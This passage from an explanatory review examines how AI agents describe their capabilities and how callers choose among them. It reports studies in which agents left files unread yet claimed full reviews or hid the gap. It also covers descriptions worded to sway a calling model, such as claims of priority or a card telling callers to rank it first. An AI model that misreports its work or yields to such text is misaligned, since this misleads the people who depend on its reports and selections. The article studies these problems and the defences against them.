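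If that holds for larger models, an agent could help its operator decide which kinds of work to list on a card, but it couldn't warn a caller that a particular attempt was about to fail. Kaddour and colleagues' results are less encouraging even about deciding what to list, though their programming tasks may have been more alike in difficulty than a set of household chores.

### Reports on finished work

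Agents also misreport what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. They define "overclaiming" as reporting work that the agent's log shows it didn't do, which is narrower than falsely claiming an ability.

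The researchers searched each log for text from every file. A single line found only in that file was enough to count the file as read. Even so, the agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Half of the models give a fair idea of the range:

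| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

Grok rarely claimed to have done a full review when it hadn't, but it usually didn't mention that its review was partial, which would also mislead a reader.

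The researchers had planted defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for runs that opened every file. In another experiment, with six of the models, an instruction to split the work among helper agents led to more complete reviews. But for every model, at least 83% of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and clicking show a similar pattern. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found that 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a claim of success.

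Such results are only indirect evidence about capability descriptions. A description is a claim about what an agent can do, and these agents could have read every file, since Smyth and colleagues ensured that each set fitted within every model's context. A card that listed "reviews code repositories" as a skill might have been true of all of them. An operator also usually writes the card, so a model's habit of exaggerating its finished work may not affect what the card says. The rates may also be unusually high. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tedious sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the percentages to other kinds of work.

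An agent's reports on its own work matter most when someone uses them to check its description. An operator might try an agent on twenty contracts, read twenty confident summaries and list contract review as a skill. A planner might keep using an agent because all its past tasks ended in the state "completed". Both would be relying on the agent's own account of its work, so neither would notice if it had skipped some of the clauses in a contract.

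## How far can the wording of a description sway the choice?

An operator can get more calls to a tool by rewording its description, without improving the tool itself. To measure this effect, researchers offer a model two or more tools that do the same job, edit one tool's description, and count how often the model calls each one.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*), took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with the one tool it needed. They gave each model two copies of the tool, one with an edited description, and ran each request with the copies in both orders. Even when the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the copy listed first for 80% of requests and the second for 14%, while Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second.

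The table shows the ratio of each model's correct uses of the edited copy to its correct uses of the original. Where the team tried several versions of an edit, the table gives the highest ratio.

| Edit | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion that the tool is best and should have priority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Famous company or person | 1.4 | 1.1 |
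| Number of users or fans | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| All of these combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

With identical descriptions and both orders averaged, GPT-4.1 used each copy for about 47% of requests. The combined edit raised the edited copy's share to 76% and cut the other's to 6%. The ratio of 12 therefore reflects about 60% more use for the operator and a loss of nearly 90% for its competitor. The user gained nothing, because GPT-4.1 still handled about 81% of requests correctly.

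Qwen2.5-7B dates from September 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Faghih and colleagues also tested eight other models of similar age. o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, was the most sensitive to assertions of priority. It used tools with such assertions over 17 times as often as the competing versions.

### Five real tools instead of two copies

Models have preferences even when nobody has edited anything. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, put together ten sets of five real tools, such as five weather services, with 100 requests that any tool in the set could answer. They measured bias as

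δ = ½ Σ |P<sub>i</sub> − 1/K|,

where P<sub>i</sub> is tool i's share of the calls and K is the number of tools. The result is the share of calls that would have to go to a different tool to make all the shares equal. If one tool gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, δ is 0.4. The seven models in the study scored between 0.25 and 0.37, even though the team rotated the order of the tools.

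The best predictor of a tool's share of selections was how closely its description resembled the request, but this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Training data may explain some of the rest. Further training a small model on text about one tool raised that tool's share from 0.6% to 12.8%.

Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, used the same ten tasks to find out how much a determined provider could gain. Their software rewrote one tool's name and description for up to ten rounds and kept the version that the model chose most often. They compared this with adding a fixed block of sales text to the description. They also tested a defence, paraphrasing, in which the caller's model restates every description in neutral language before choosing. The table shows how often each model chose the promoted tool:

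| Model | No promotion | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | Sales text | Sales text, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |

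The often-quoted rise from about 20% to over 80% comes from the most susceptible model, and the average across the six models was 56%. The fixed sales text worked better than the automated rewriting for five of the six. A provider doesn't need to know which model its callers use. DeepSeek chose tools promoted with other models' help about 60% of the time, though Gemini and Llama mostly chose them 20% to 40% of the time.

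Paraphrasing removed most of the advantage of the fixed sales text but was much less effective against ToolTweak. When the software could take the defence into account, it still reached between 34% and 68%, depending on the model. Paraphrasing also adds work for the caller on every description, and Sneh and colleagues did not measure how much work it adds or whether the new wording loses useful details.

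They also considered rejecting descriptions with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. But the promotional descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the originals on average, and the two groups overlapped almost completely. Any threshold strict enough to catch the promotional descriptions would also reject many honest ones.

In Blankenstein and colleagues' defence, a small model, Qwen3 14B, lists the tools that can do the task, and software then picks one of them at random. In 1,000 tests, 99.6% of the tools the model listed were suitable, and it listed 88.6% of all the suitable tools. Because the pick is random, persuasive wording can't give a tool on the list a better chance than the others.

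The drawback is that the caller can no longer choose the best provider. Suppose the planner in the contract review finds five summarisers that all list the skill, and one of them runs on the cheap model that confuses the parties. The planner will send a fifth of its contracts to that one. The tests also didn't use promotional descriptions, which might influence the model that draws up the list.

### Praise, facts and limits

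Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested which kinds of sales language work. In the main study, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini chose between two tools that did the same job. One description had extra praise with no checkable content, and neutral filler kept the two descriptions about equally long. Wang fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The table shows the change in the share of trials in which the model chose the edited tool, in percentage points:

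| Added to the description | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | +31 | +39 |
| Claims of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Expert endorsement | +7 | +24 |
| Promises of good outcomes | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds | +44 | +43 |
| A checkable specification | +28 | +40 |

All four kinds together raised the tool's share from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, did only about as well as a superlative.

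The table covers 11 application areas for nano but only three for mini. In areas that Wang had held back for a final test, the combined praise still added 35 points for nano and about 31 for mini. The effects of single kinds of praise were no longer statistically significant there, but that test was too small to detect moderate effects. The results are also provisional, because independent raters had not yet confirmed that the praise contained no checkable claims.

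Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that was unable to do the job, but only when the tool's numeric limit was too low for the task. In those cases, the combined praise raised the rate at which nano chose the tool from 16% to 51%, and mini from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a praised tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang separated the two types of limit only after seeing the data, so this finding needs a new test.

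Nano did worst when the units differed. Asked to handle a 300 MB file, it chose a praised tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials, and it still chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without the praise. When the task was to email 120 people, it chose a praised tool limited to three recipients in only 20% of trials. The planner may also struggle with a summariser whose accuracy falls above 8,000 tokens, since it has to work out how many tokens a 40-page contract contains.

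### Do newer models resist better?

Wang also ran an exploratory study in which five models chose between a neutral description and a sales-heavy one. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy one in about 95% of trials, o4-mini in 92%, GPT-5.4-mini in 82%, GPT-5.4-nano in 81% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 68%. The first two models date from 2024 and 2025 and the other three from 2026, so newer models might appear more resistant.

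The evidence for this is weak. Claude tended to choose the second tool in the list, which pulled its rate of choosing the sales-heavy description towards 50%. In the two areas where this tendency was weak, it chose that description 89% of the time. With five tools to choose from, Claude chose the sales-heavy one in 47% of trials, compared with 20% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4-mini chose it every time. In Sneh and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1, one of the oldest models, was the least affected. Wang's 2026 models are also small or mid-sized, and Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger models, so the strongest current models may do better.

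Newer models still react to details with no bearing on quality, according to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026). In August and September 2026, Li, Qiao and Gao tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, changing one part of a tool's definition at a time. Descriptions that explained the parameters or results made models clearly more likely to choose a tool in 21 of 30 comparisons and clearly less likely in none.

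The input schema had an even larger effect. If one of two email tools called its address field "recipient_id" instead of "to", the models chose it only 1–10% of the time. With "receiver" they chose it 35–51% of the time. This is probably because "recipient_id" suggests an internal identifier, while the request supplied an email address. Such differences are common. Among 367,174 MCP tools that Li and colleagues collected, the 169 called "send_email" had 78 different sets of parameters.

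The models did use the schema when the task depended on it. If a request named someone to copy in and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. This fits Wang's result for regions and languages: wording and order matter most when nothing obvious rules a candidate out.

### What a registry can change

Two of Wang's remedies leave the sales text in place. In the three areas where that text had worked best, a "Sponsored" label lowered the sales-heavy tool's share by 26 to 34 points for four of the five models. The label hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's choices, and four of the five models still chose the labelled tool more than half the time. A general warning in the caller's instructions that some tools were commercial partners had a clear effect, of 12 points, only on Claude.

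Another remedy is for the registry to show each tool's capabilities and limits in separate fields. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the capable tool when the other tool's numeric limit was too low:

| What the model read | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with praise for the weaker tool | 49% | 89% |
| Fields plus the sales text | 75% | 87% |
| Fields only | 88% | 100% |

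Nano had already chosen correctly 84% of the time from prose without praise. The fields therefore helped mostly by weakening the praise, and for mini only removing the sales text helped. When descriptions were identical, both GPT-5.4 models favoured the first tool over the second by 72 percentage points. Wang also recommends randomising the order of the list, which doesn't remove a model's preference for a position but spreads the benefit evenly among providers.

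Many existing descriptions lack the facts that such fields would need. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 32,000 descriptions from three agent marketplaces (OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze and Baidu Wenxin). Almost all stated what the agent does, but at least 89% left out what input it accepts, at least 74% left out what it returns, and at least 94% left out the conditions for using it. At least 23% had other content, such as unlimited claims of ability or remarks aimed at the planning agent.

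Yu and colleagues' defence, DescGuard, rewrites each description when an agent registers. It keeps only what the agent does, accepts, returns and requires. It deletes unlimited claims and anything about how the planner or other agents should behave, and it adds nothing that the provider left out. They tried it on a team of agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, which succeeded at 84% of a set of general assistant tasks when all the descriptions were honest:

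| Type of manipulation | Success without DescGuard | With DescGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the work into too many steps | 69% | 86% |
| Keeping a useful agent out of the plan | 37% | 84% |
| Demanding unnecessary effort | 67% | 82% |

When descriptions were honest, DescGuard lowered the success rate from 84.3% to 82.4%. These percentages fit a set of 51 tasks, so the drop appears to be a single task and could easily be due to chance.

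A registry needs to rewrite each description only once, whereas callers who paraphrase descriptions themselves repeat the work. But every caller then depends on the registry's version. Neutral rewriting also can't correct a false claim that is already in plain language, so the cheap summariser's card would still list indemnification summaries as a skill.

### Agent Cards with manipulative text

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, looked for manipulation in published Agent Cards. They ran the scan of 36.1 million domains that found 310 cards. The domains came from a March 2026 web crawl, and the scan kept only cards with all eight fields that A2A 1.0 requires. This requirement helps explain why APIs.io, which used a looser check, counted more cards.

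Two people independently labelled every card and agreed on 300 of the 310. After discussing the other ten, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, whose operator had written in the description that callers should rank it first. The labels cover only the text, so a benign card may still list a skill that the agent lacks, by mistake or on purpose, even if the card's signature is valid.

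Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide manipulation into three classes, which together contain ten types. The first class aims to influence which agent the caller selects, for example through instructions to the caller's model or unsupported performance figures. The second misrepresents what the agent can do. The third hides problems from automated checks.

Their checker, SecCard, first verifies a card's format. It then applies fixed rules and uses a separate language model, which has no tools or memory, to judge the text. The published results cover only that judge. The team tested it on 60 benign cards from the scan and ten altered versions of each, one for each type of manipulation. GPT-5.5, used as the judge, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the originals.

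That 1.7% is one card out of 60, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. The 310 cards from the scan give a better estimate. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign cards (5.0%) and caught 25 of the other 28 (89.3%).

The test on altered cards probably overstates how well the judge detects manipulation, because the team inserted known types of manipulation into otherwise clean cards, while many real cases are borderline. All ten disagreements between the human labellers were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. The scan contained only one clearly malicious card, so it provides little evidence of how well the judge would catch serious attacks. Neither test measured whether the flagged text would have swayed a caller.

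Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble when manipulated cards are rare. If a share p of all cards is manipulated, the judge catches a share r of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the honest ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

For 100,000 cards, the two sets of rates give:

| Manipulated cards | Caught (r = 97.0%) | False alarms (f = 1.7%) | Correct alarms | Correct alarms at the rates for real cards |
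|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,700 | 1,530 | 86% | 66% |
| 1% | 970 | 1,683 | 37% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 1,698 | 5% | 2% |

In the scan, 9% of the cards were suspicious or malicious, which is close to the first row. Only one card in 310 (0.3%) was clearly malicious. For someone looking only for clear attacks, the rate falls between the last two rows, and most alarms would be false.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged card. A planner with 20 summarisers to choose from can skip one and lose little. A registry that rejects flagged cards might shut out an honest operator until the operator rewords its description. If 0.1% of cards are manipulated, a person who reviews every alarm reads 17 or 18 honest cards for each manipulated one, even at the more favourable rates.

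The choice of judge also makes a large difference. On the real cards, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 suspicious or malicious ones but flagged 46% of the benign ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught 82% of the suspicious or malicious cards and flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. On another set of 260 manipulated cards, which a language model had written from scratch, the share caught ranged from 26% for Mistral Nemo to 92% for GPT-5.5.

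GPT-5.5 took about 4.4 seconds to check each card, so a planner that checked 20 candidates one after another would wait about a minute and a half before its first call. A registry could check each card once and recheck it only when its text changes.

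## Why does honest description not win out by itself?

Competition can reward honest descriptions only if callers can tell good providers from bad ones and switch to the good ones. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed what can happen when buyers can't tell the difference. He used the example of used cars, where the seller usually knows whether the car is a "lemon", American slang for a bad one.

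Suppose that cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality x at x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But buyers can't see quality, so all cars have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. Lowering the price drives out the better cars among those that remain. At every price, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers on average than the price, so no cars are sold.

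Mittal argues that open networks of agents have the same problem. The provider knows how reliable it is, but the caller sees only the provider's claim, which the provider can make for free. Unlike a car's owner, who is stuck with the car's quality, an agent's operator can improve the agent by paying for a better model or more testing. Much of Mittal's argument is about whether that would be worth the money.

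### Why free claims tell callers nothing

In Mittal's model, a reliable provider succeeds with probability r<sub>H</sub> and an unreliable one with the lower probability r<sub>L</sub>. Callers reward providers they think are more reliable with more work or higher fees. The gain from passing as reliable, g, is the reward for a provider callers think is reliable minus the reward for one they think is unreliable. Mittal's example uses r<sub>L</sub> = 0.55 and r<sub>H</sub> = 0.92 and sets the reward equal to the perceived chance of success, so g = 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37.

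Suppose callers trust providers that list clause summaries as a skill more than providers that don't. An unreliable provider can add the skill to its card without effort or penalty and get the higher reward, so it does. The same applies to any other wording that callers trust more. In the end every provider makes equally trusted claims, and a caller learns nothing from them. If half of the providers are reliable, the caller's best estimate for each is the average, 0.735. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, reliable and unreliable providers behave differently, so callers can tell them apart.

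Now suppose that an unreliable provider could become reliable by paying 0.10. Callers would see the same claim and still expect 0.735, because one provider is too small to change the average. The provider would get the same reward as before, minus 0.10. So nobody pays, even though each improvement would be worth 0.37. Every provider ends up at 0.55, and callers come to expect 0.55.

Providers that are already reliable may also leave. A provider that can earn 0.80 from private customers has no reason to stay in an open market that pays 0.735. Once all such providers have left, the average falls to 0.55. Akerlof counts this lost honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

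### How much a test has to cost

Suppose that providers can now take a test, and that callers trust those that pass. Passing costs a reliable provider c<sub>H</sub>. It costs an unreliable provider c<sub>H</sub> + c, perhaps because it has to rent a better model for the day. The test separates the two types if both of these conditions hold:

- Reliable providers take it, which requires c<sub>H</sub> ≤ g.
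- Unreliable providers don't, which requires g ≤ c<sub>H</sub> + c.

Together, these give

c<sub>H</sub> ≤ g ≤ c<sub>H</sub> + c.

The gain from looking reliable has to be at least what the test costs a reliable provider and at most what it costs an unreliable one. If g is exactly c<sub>H</sub> + c, unreliable providers are indifferent, so Mittal requires the second inequality to be strict. Here are three tests with g = 0.37, assuming that half of the providers are reliable:

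| Cost to a reliable provider (c<sub>H</sub>) | Extra cost to an unreliable one (c) | Total for an unreliable one | Who takes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Both types |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Only reliable providers |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Nobody |

Mittal often shortens the condition to c > g, which can mislead. In his main text, c is the whole cost of keeping up a false claim, so c > g states only the second condition. In his proofs, c is only the extra cost, so c > g is correct only if the test is free for reliable providers. With that meaning, the second test in the table works although c is less than g, and the third fails although c is greater.

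If becoming reliable costs less than g − c<sub>H</sub>, a test that separates the types also makes it worthwhile. With the second test, that limit is 0.27, so a provider would now pay the 0.10 to become reliable.

But the second test costs a reliable provider 0.10, leaving it with 0.82 instead of 0.92. If 80% of providers were already reliable, a reliable provider would do better without the test, because callers would expect 0.846 from everyone. In Mittal's model, however, such a market wouldn't last without a test, because providers would have no reason to keep paying for reliability.

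### Signalling, screening and reputation

The condition above is a version of one that Spence (1973) derived in *Job Market Signaling*. In his example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and employers can't tell which is which. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Education adds nothing to what either group produces. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least level y* and 1 to everyone else, only the more productive workers reach y* as long as y* is between 1 and 2. In Mittal's terms, g is 1, c<sub>H</sub> is y*/2 and the total cost to the other type is y*.

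This is signalling, in which the better-informed side proves its quality by doing something costly. The signal must cost a low-quality provider more than a high-quality one. An expensive website is a poor signal of good clause summaries, because a bad summariser can buy one for the same price.

In screening, the less-informed side designs a choice that makes the other side reveal what it knows. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) describes the classic model, by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in which insurers offer two policies. High-risk customers choose full cover at a high premium, while low-risk customers choose a low premium and agree to pay part of any loss themselves.

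A planner could do something similar with fees. It could offer summarisers either a flat 55 cents per summary, or a dollar for a correct summary with a 50-cent penalty for a wrong one. A provider that is right 92% of the time would choose the second offer, which would earn it 88 cents on average. One that is right 55% of the time would average only about 33 cents that way, so it would take the flat fee. The planner would learn which type it had from the choice alone, but it would need some way to find out afterwards whether a summary was correct.

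Reputation makes today's false claim costly tomorrow. Let p be the chance in each period that callers catch a false claim, and let δ be the value to the provider of a dollar next period, relative to a dollar now. Mittal estimates the expected loss from overclaiming at roughly

δpg / (1 − δ).

If δ is 0.9, the loss is 9pg, which exceeds the gain g when callers catch more than about 11% of false claims. If δ is 0.5, the loss is only pg, so reputation alone can never make the loss exceed the gain. At either value of δ, a provider that can drop its name and start again under a new one has little to lose.

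### Mittal's Trust Layer

Mittal proposes a "Trust Layer" above MCP and A2A that combines all three remedies. For signalling, providers would publish measured success rates and the evidence for them. For screening, a caller could send a challenge task with a known answer, or accept an attestation, a signed statement from an independent evaluator. For reputation, a public log would record results under each agent's identity. Evidence would expire after a set time, or when the provider changed the model behind its agent. This last rule is weak on its own, since callers may depend on the provider to announce the change.

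One objection is that callers would now have to trust the evaluators. Mittal answers that evaluators should publish transcripts that others can reproduce, so that anyone can catch an invented result by rerunning the test. Evaluators could also put up money that they would lose if a rerun showed that their scores were inflated. A caller that trusted no evaluator could run its own challenge tasks, at greater expense. Mittal concedes that a provider and an evaluator could profit from collusion for a while, and that rerunning a test won't reveal that someone chose the questions to favor the provider.

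The layer would matter more when agents pass work along. The earlier chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, is right 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time if their errors are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance of failure is at most the sum of the three failure rates, 45%, so the chain succeeds at least 55% of the time. If the agents tend to fail on the same inputs, the chain does better than 61%, up to a maximum of 85%. But shared errors make second opinions less useful, because two agents may give the same wrong answer.

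A check that catches a share v of an agent's errors raises its effective success rate from r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − v).

If checks catch half of the errors, each 85% reliable agent counts as 92.5% reliable, and the chain as 79%. These figures are optimistic because they count every caught error as a success, even though a planner that finds an error in a summary still has to get a correct one.

Mittal hasn't built the layer, but he has simulated the market. Half of the providers start out reliable, and all can revise their choices over many rounds. When claims are free, almost all providers stop paying for reliability, and callers' success rate falls to 0.55. With the layer, when a false claim costs a provider 1.5 times what it gains, 58% of providers stay reliable and callers' success rate stays near 0.92.

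As Mittal stresses, these results are not evidence about real agents. He chose the success rates, and the program follows the assumptions of the proofs, so its results were almost certain to agree with them. One comparison also overstates the layer's benefit. For a chain of five agents, the simulation gives a success rate of about 5% with free claims and over 80% with the layer, but only the chain with the layer has a check at every step. With the same checks, the unreliable agents in the free-claims chain would reach 28%.

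### Do the assumptions hold?

The proof that nobody pays for reliability assumes that callers never find out how good a provider is, but they often do. A caller can run the code an agent wrote and drop the agent if the code fails, so a reliable provider earns more through repeat business. The assumption fits best for what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after the purchase. The indemnification summary is close to one, since the planner may not learn that the summary is wrong until the parties are in a dispute.

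Seeing results may also help less than expected. In Erlei and Meub's *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.1 bought and sold repairs of this kind. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, only the seller knew which, and the seller could save money with a cheap treatment that fixed only small problems. In single encounters, most markets broke down unless sellers were liable for fixing the problem or were told to value overall welfare. Over 16 rounds, in which buyers saw their own payoffs, most buyers took part, but they looked mainly at prices and sellers kept cheating. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects.

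The experiment made it hard for reputation to work, because buyers couldn't share their experiences and everyone knew when the game would end. In theory, a selfish seller who knows which round is last has no reason to protect its reputation in that round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the start. The experiment also tested only one model, with 15 markets per condition. Still, it shows that a caller can see bad results and fail to punish the provider.

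Providers may not respond to punishment. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four older models write product listings in a simulated marketplace. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the attributes the models added were unsupported, despite instructions to be honest. This supports Mittal's view that free claims encourage exaggeration. But a penalty that lowered a seller's rating and sales barely changed what the models wrote. The share of unsupported attributes fell, by 17 to 62 percentage points, only when a falling rating also triggered a note prompting the models to reconsider what might have reduced their sales.

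Mittal's condition for separation assumes that providers weigh losses against gains, which these models didn't do unprompted. A company that writes its own Agent Card probably would. A penalty can also protect callers even if the provider keeps lying, because it sends callers to other providers.

Outside parties can also vouch for quality, which contradicts the assumption that callers have only the provider's claim to rely on. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, chains and licences as ways markets cope. A brand, for example, lets disappointed buyers retaliate by avoiding all of a company's products. These remedies may be why tests of his theory have had mixed results. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a study of used pickup trucks that found no lemons effect, and notes that signalling and screening partly remove the effect such studies look for.

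A label can help even if it is incomplete. In an experiment by Erlei, Cau and colleagues (*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, 2026), people could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing each system's accuracy, but not a second measure of its quality, improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. It helped less when bad systems were most common. The accuracy figures were true because the researchers supplied them, but on an open network someone would have to verify them.

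Vouching also has drawbacks. Akerlof warns that the institutions that vouch can concentrate power, and new providers have no track record. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs (2025)* argues that hidden quality will especially hurt newly introduced agents, which may then get fewer chances to prove themselves.

The evidence from tools seems to contradict the lemons model most directly. Going by Shi and colleagues' checks, about seven in eight MCP tool descriptions match their code, although nothing enforces this. One explanation is that g is often close to zero. A volunteer who publishes a free tool gains little from extra calls, and so under the model has no reason to lie. Another is that many people are honest even when they would gain from lying.

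Listing a skill becomes informative when many unreliable providers honestly leave it off their cards. Suppose half of 100 summarisers are reliable, and 40 of the 50 unreliable ones don't list the skill. The 60 that list it succeed 86% of the time on average, compared with 73.5% if all 100 had listed it. An honest provider then has a reason to improve so that it can make the claim truthfully. But lying also becomes more profitable, because callers trust the claim more, so descriptions could become less accurate as agents start to compete for paid work. As with the clause summariser, callers learn little about r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>L</sub> from a description that matches its code.

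Finally, Mittal assumes in his model that providers know their own reliability, but he is inconsistent about this. In his proofs, unreliable providers imitate reliable ones on purpose, but elsewhere he describes overclaiming as an honest report of a mistaken belief. The second description fits the evidence better when an AI model assesses itself, since Kaddour et al. and Barkan both found that models overestimate their chances of success.

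Free claims are just as uninformative when providers sincerely overclaim, but some of the remedies rely on unreliable providers to rule themselves out, which an overconfident provider may not do. When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed its programming work, it estimated that it was right 77% of the time, but it was right only 22% of the time. A provider with the same overconfidence, offered the planner's two fees, would expect about 66 cents from the dollar with a penalty and choose it over the flat 55 cents, just as a reliable provider would. It would then lose an average of 17 cents per summary. The planner could identify it only by checking its answers, because its choice of fee would match a reliable provider's.

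## What do signatures and credentials prove?

A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular text, but not that the text is true. It does little about the lemons problem, because the operator of a bad summariser can sign a card as easily as the operator of a good one. A credential from an independent examiner could do more, but only if the examiner tests the agent.

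To sign something, an operator generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Software reduces the text to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the text. If even one character has changed, the hash is different and the check fails. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key, though a thief who copies the key can sign as its owner.

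### Tying a card to a key and a name

Two copies of an Agent Card can hold the same data but have different hashes because their fields are in a different order. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A therefore puts a card into a standard form with fixed rules for field order and spacing before signing. The signature comes with the key's name and the address of a key set that contains the key.

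According to AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to the AG2 agent framework, someone who tampers with an unsigned card could send the caller's requests to another host, remove an access requirement or add skills that the agent lacks. An encrypted connection to the provider's own website gives some protection, so signatures matter most when a card reaches the caller through a registry or a stored copy. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and verification separately.

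A valid signature alone doesn't prove that a card is genuine. An attacker who replaces the card can sign the new version with their own key and give the address of their own key set, and the check will pass. The caller therefore needs to decide in advance whose keys it accepts. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* adds that the caller needs rules on how to obtain keys, which signing algorithms to allow and how to handle revoked keys.

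Other schemes tie an agent or its listing to a name. The Agent Name Service does this with certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a certain name. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, describe it as a directory modelled on DNS, where agents register, renew their registration and can be looked up by capability. They consider it mainly a naming and secure discovery layer. The table shows what a planner would learn from each scheme about the clause summariser:

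| Scheme | What it ties together | What the planner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A card | The card's text and a key | The text is the same as when the key's holder signed it |
| MCP Registry | A server's name and a domain or GitHub account | The publisher controlled clauses.example when it registered the name |
| ARD | An entry's identifier and the publisher's domain | The identity in the trust section belongs to clauses.example |
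| Agent Name Service | An agent's name and a key | A certificate authority accepted that the key belongs to this name |

A publisher usually proves control of a domain by putting a random value chosen by the registry on its website or in its DNS records. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the automated version of this check that is used to issue website certificates. The registry then adds its own ending to the verified domain, so abc.com becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. For an agent without a domain, the registry can ask it to sign a challenge with its key, or review the organisation behind it.

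The design offers three levels of authentication. "Basic" checks the certificates on a connection. "Enhanced" also consults a public log, so that nobody can secretly replace a registered certificate, and "advanced" compares the certificate's key with signed DNS records. A higher level means that an agent's name is better proven, but a planner could easily misread it as a sign of ability. An agent with advanced authentication may be worse at summarising clauses than one with basic authentication. The prototype's results also don't measure ability; they report speeds of over 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches per second.

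### A correctly signed false claim

Suppose the operator of the cheap summariser follows all these procedures honestly. It owns clauses.example, signs its card with its own key, registers the name and obtains a certificate. On the card, the operator writes that the agent "states which party indemnifies which". The planner successfully verifies the signature, the domain and the certificate, then sends the contract and gets back a summary with the parties swapped.

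None of the checks could have caught this, because none involves reading a clause. If the operator later switches to an even cheaper model, the signature will still be valid, because the card's text won't have changed.

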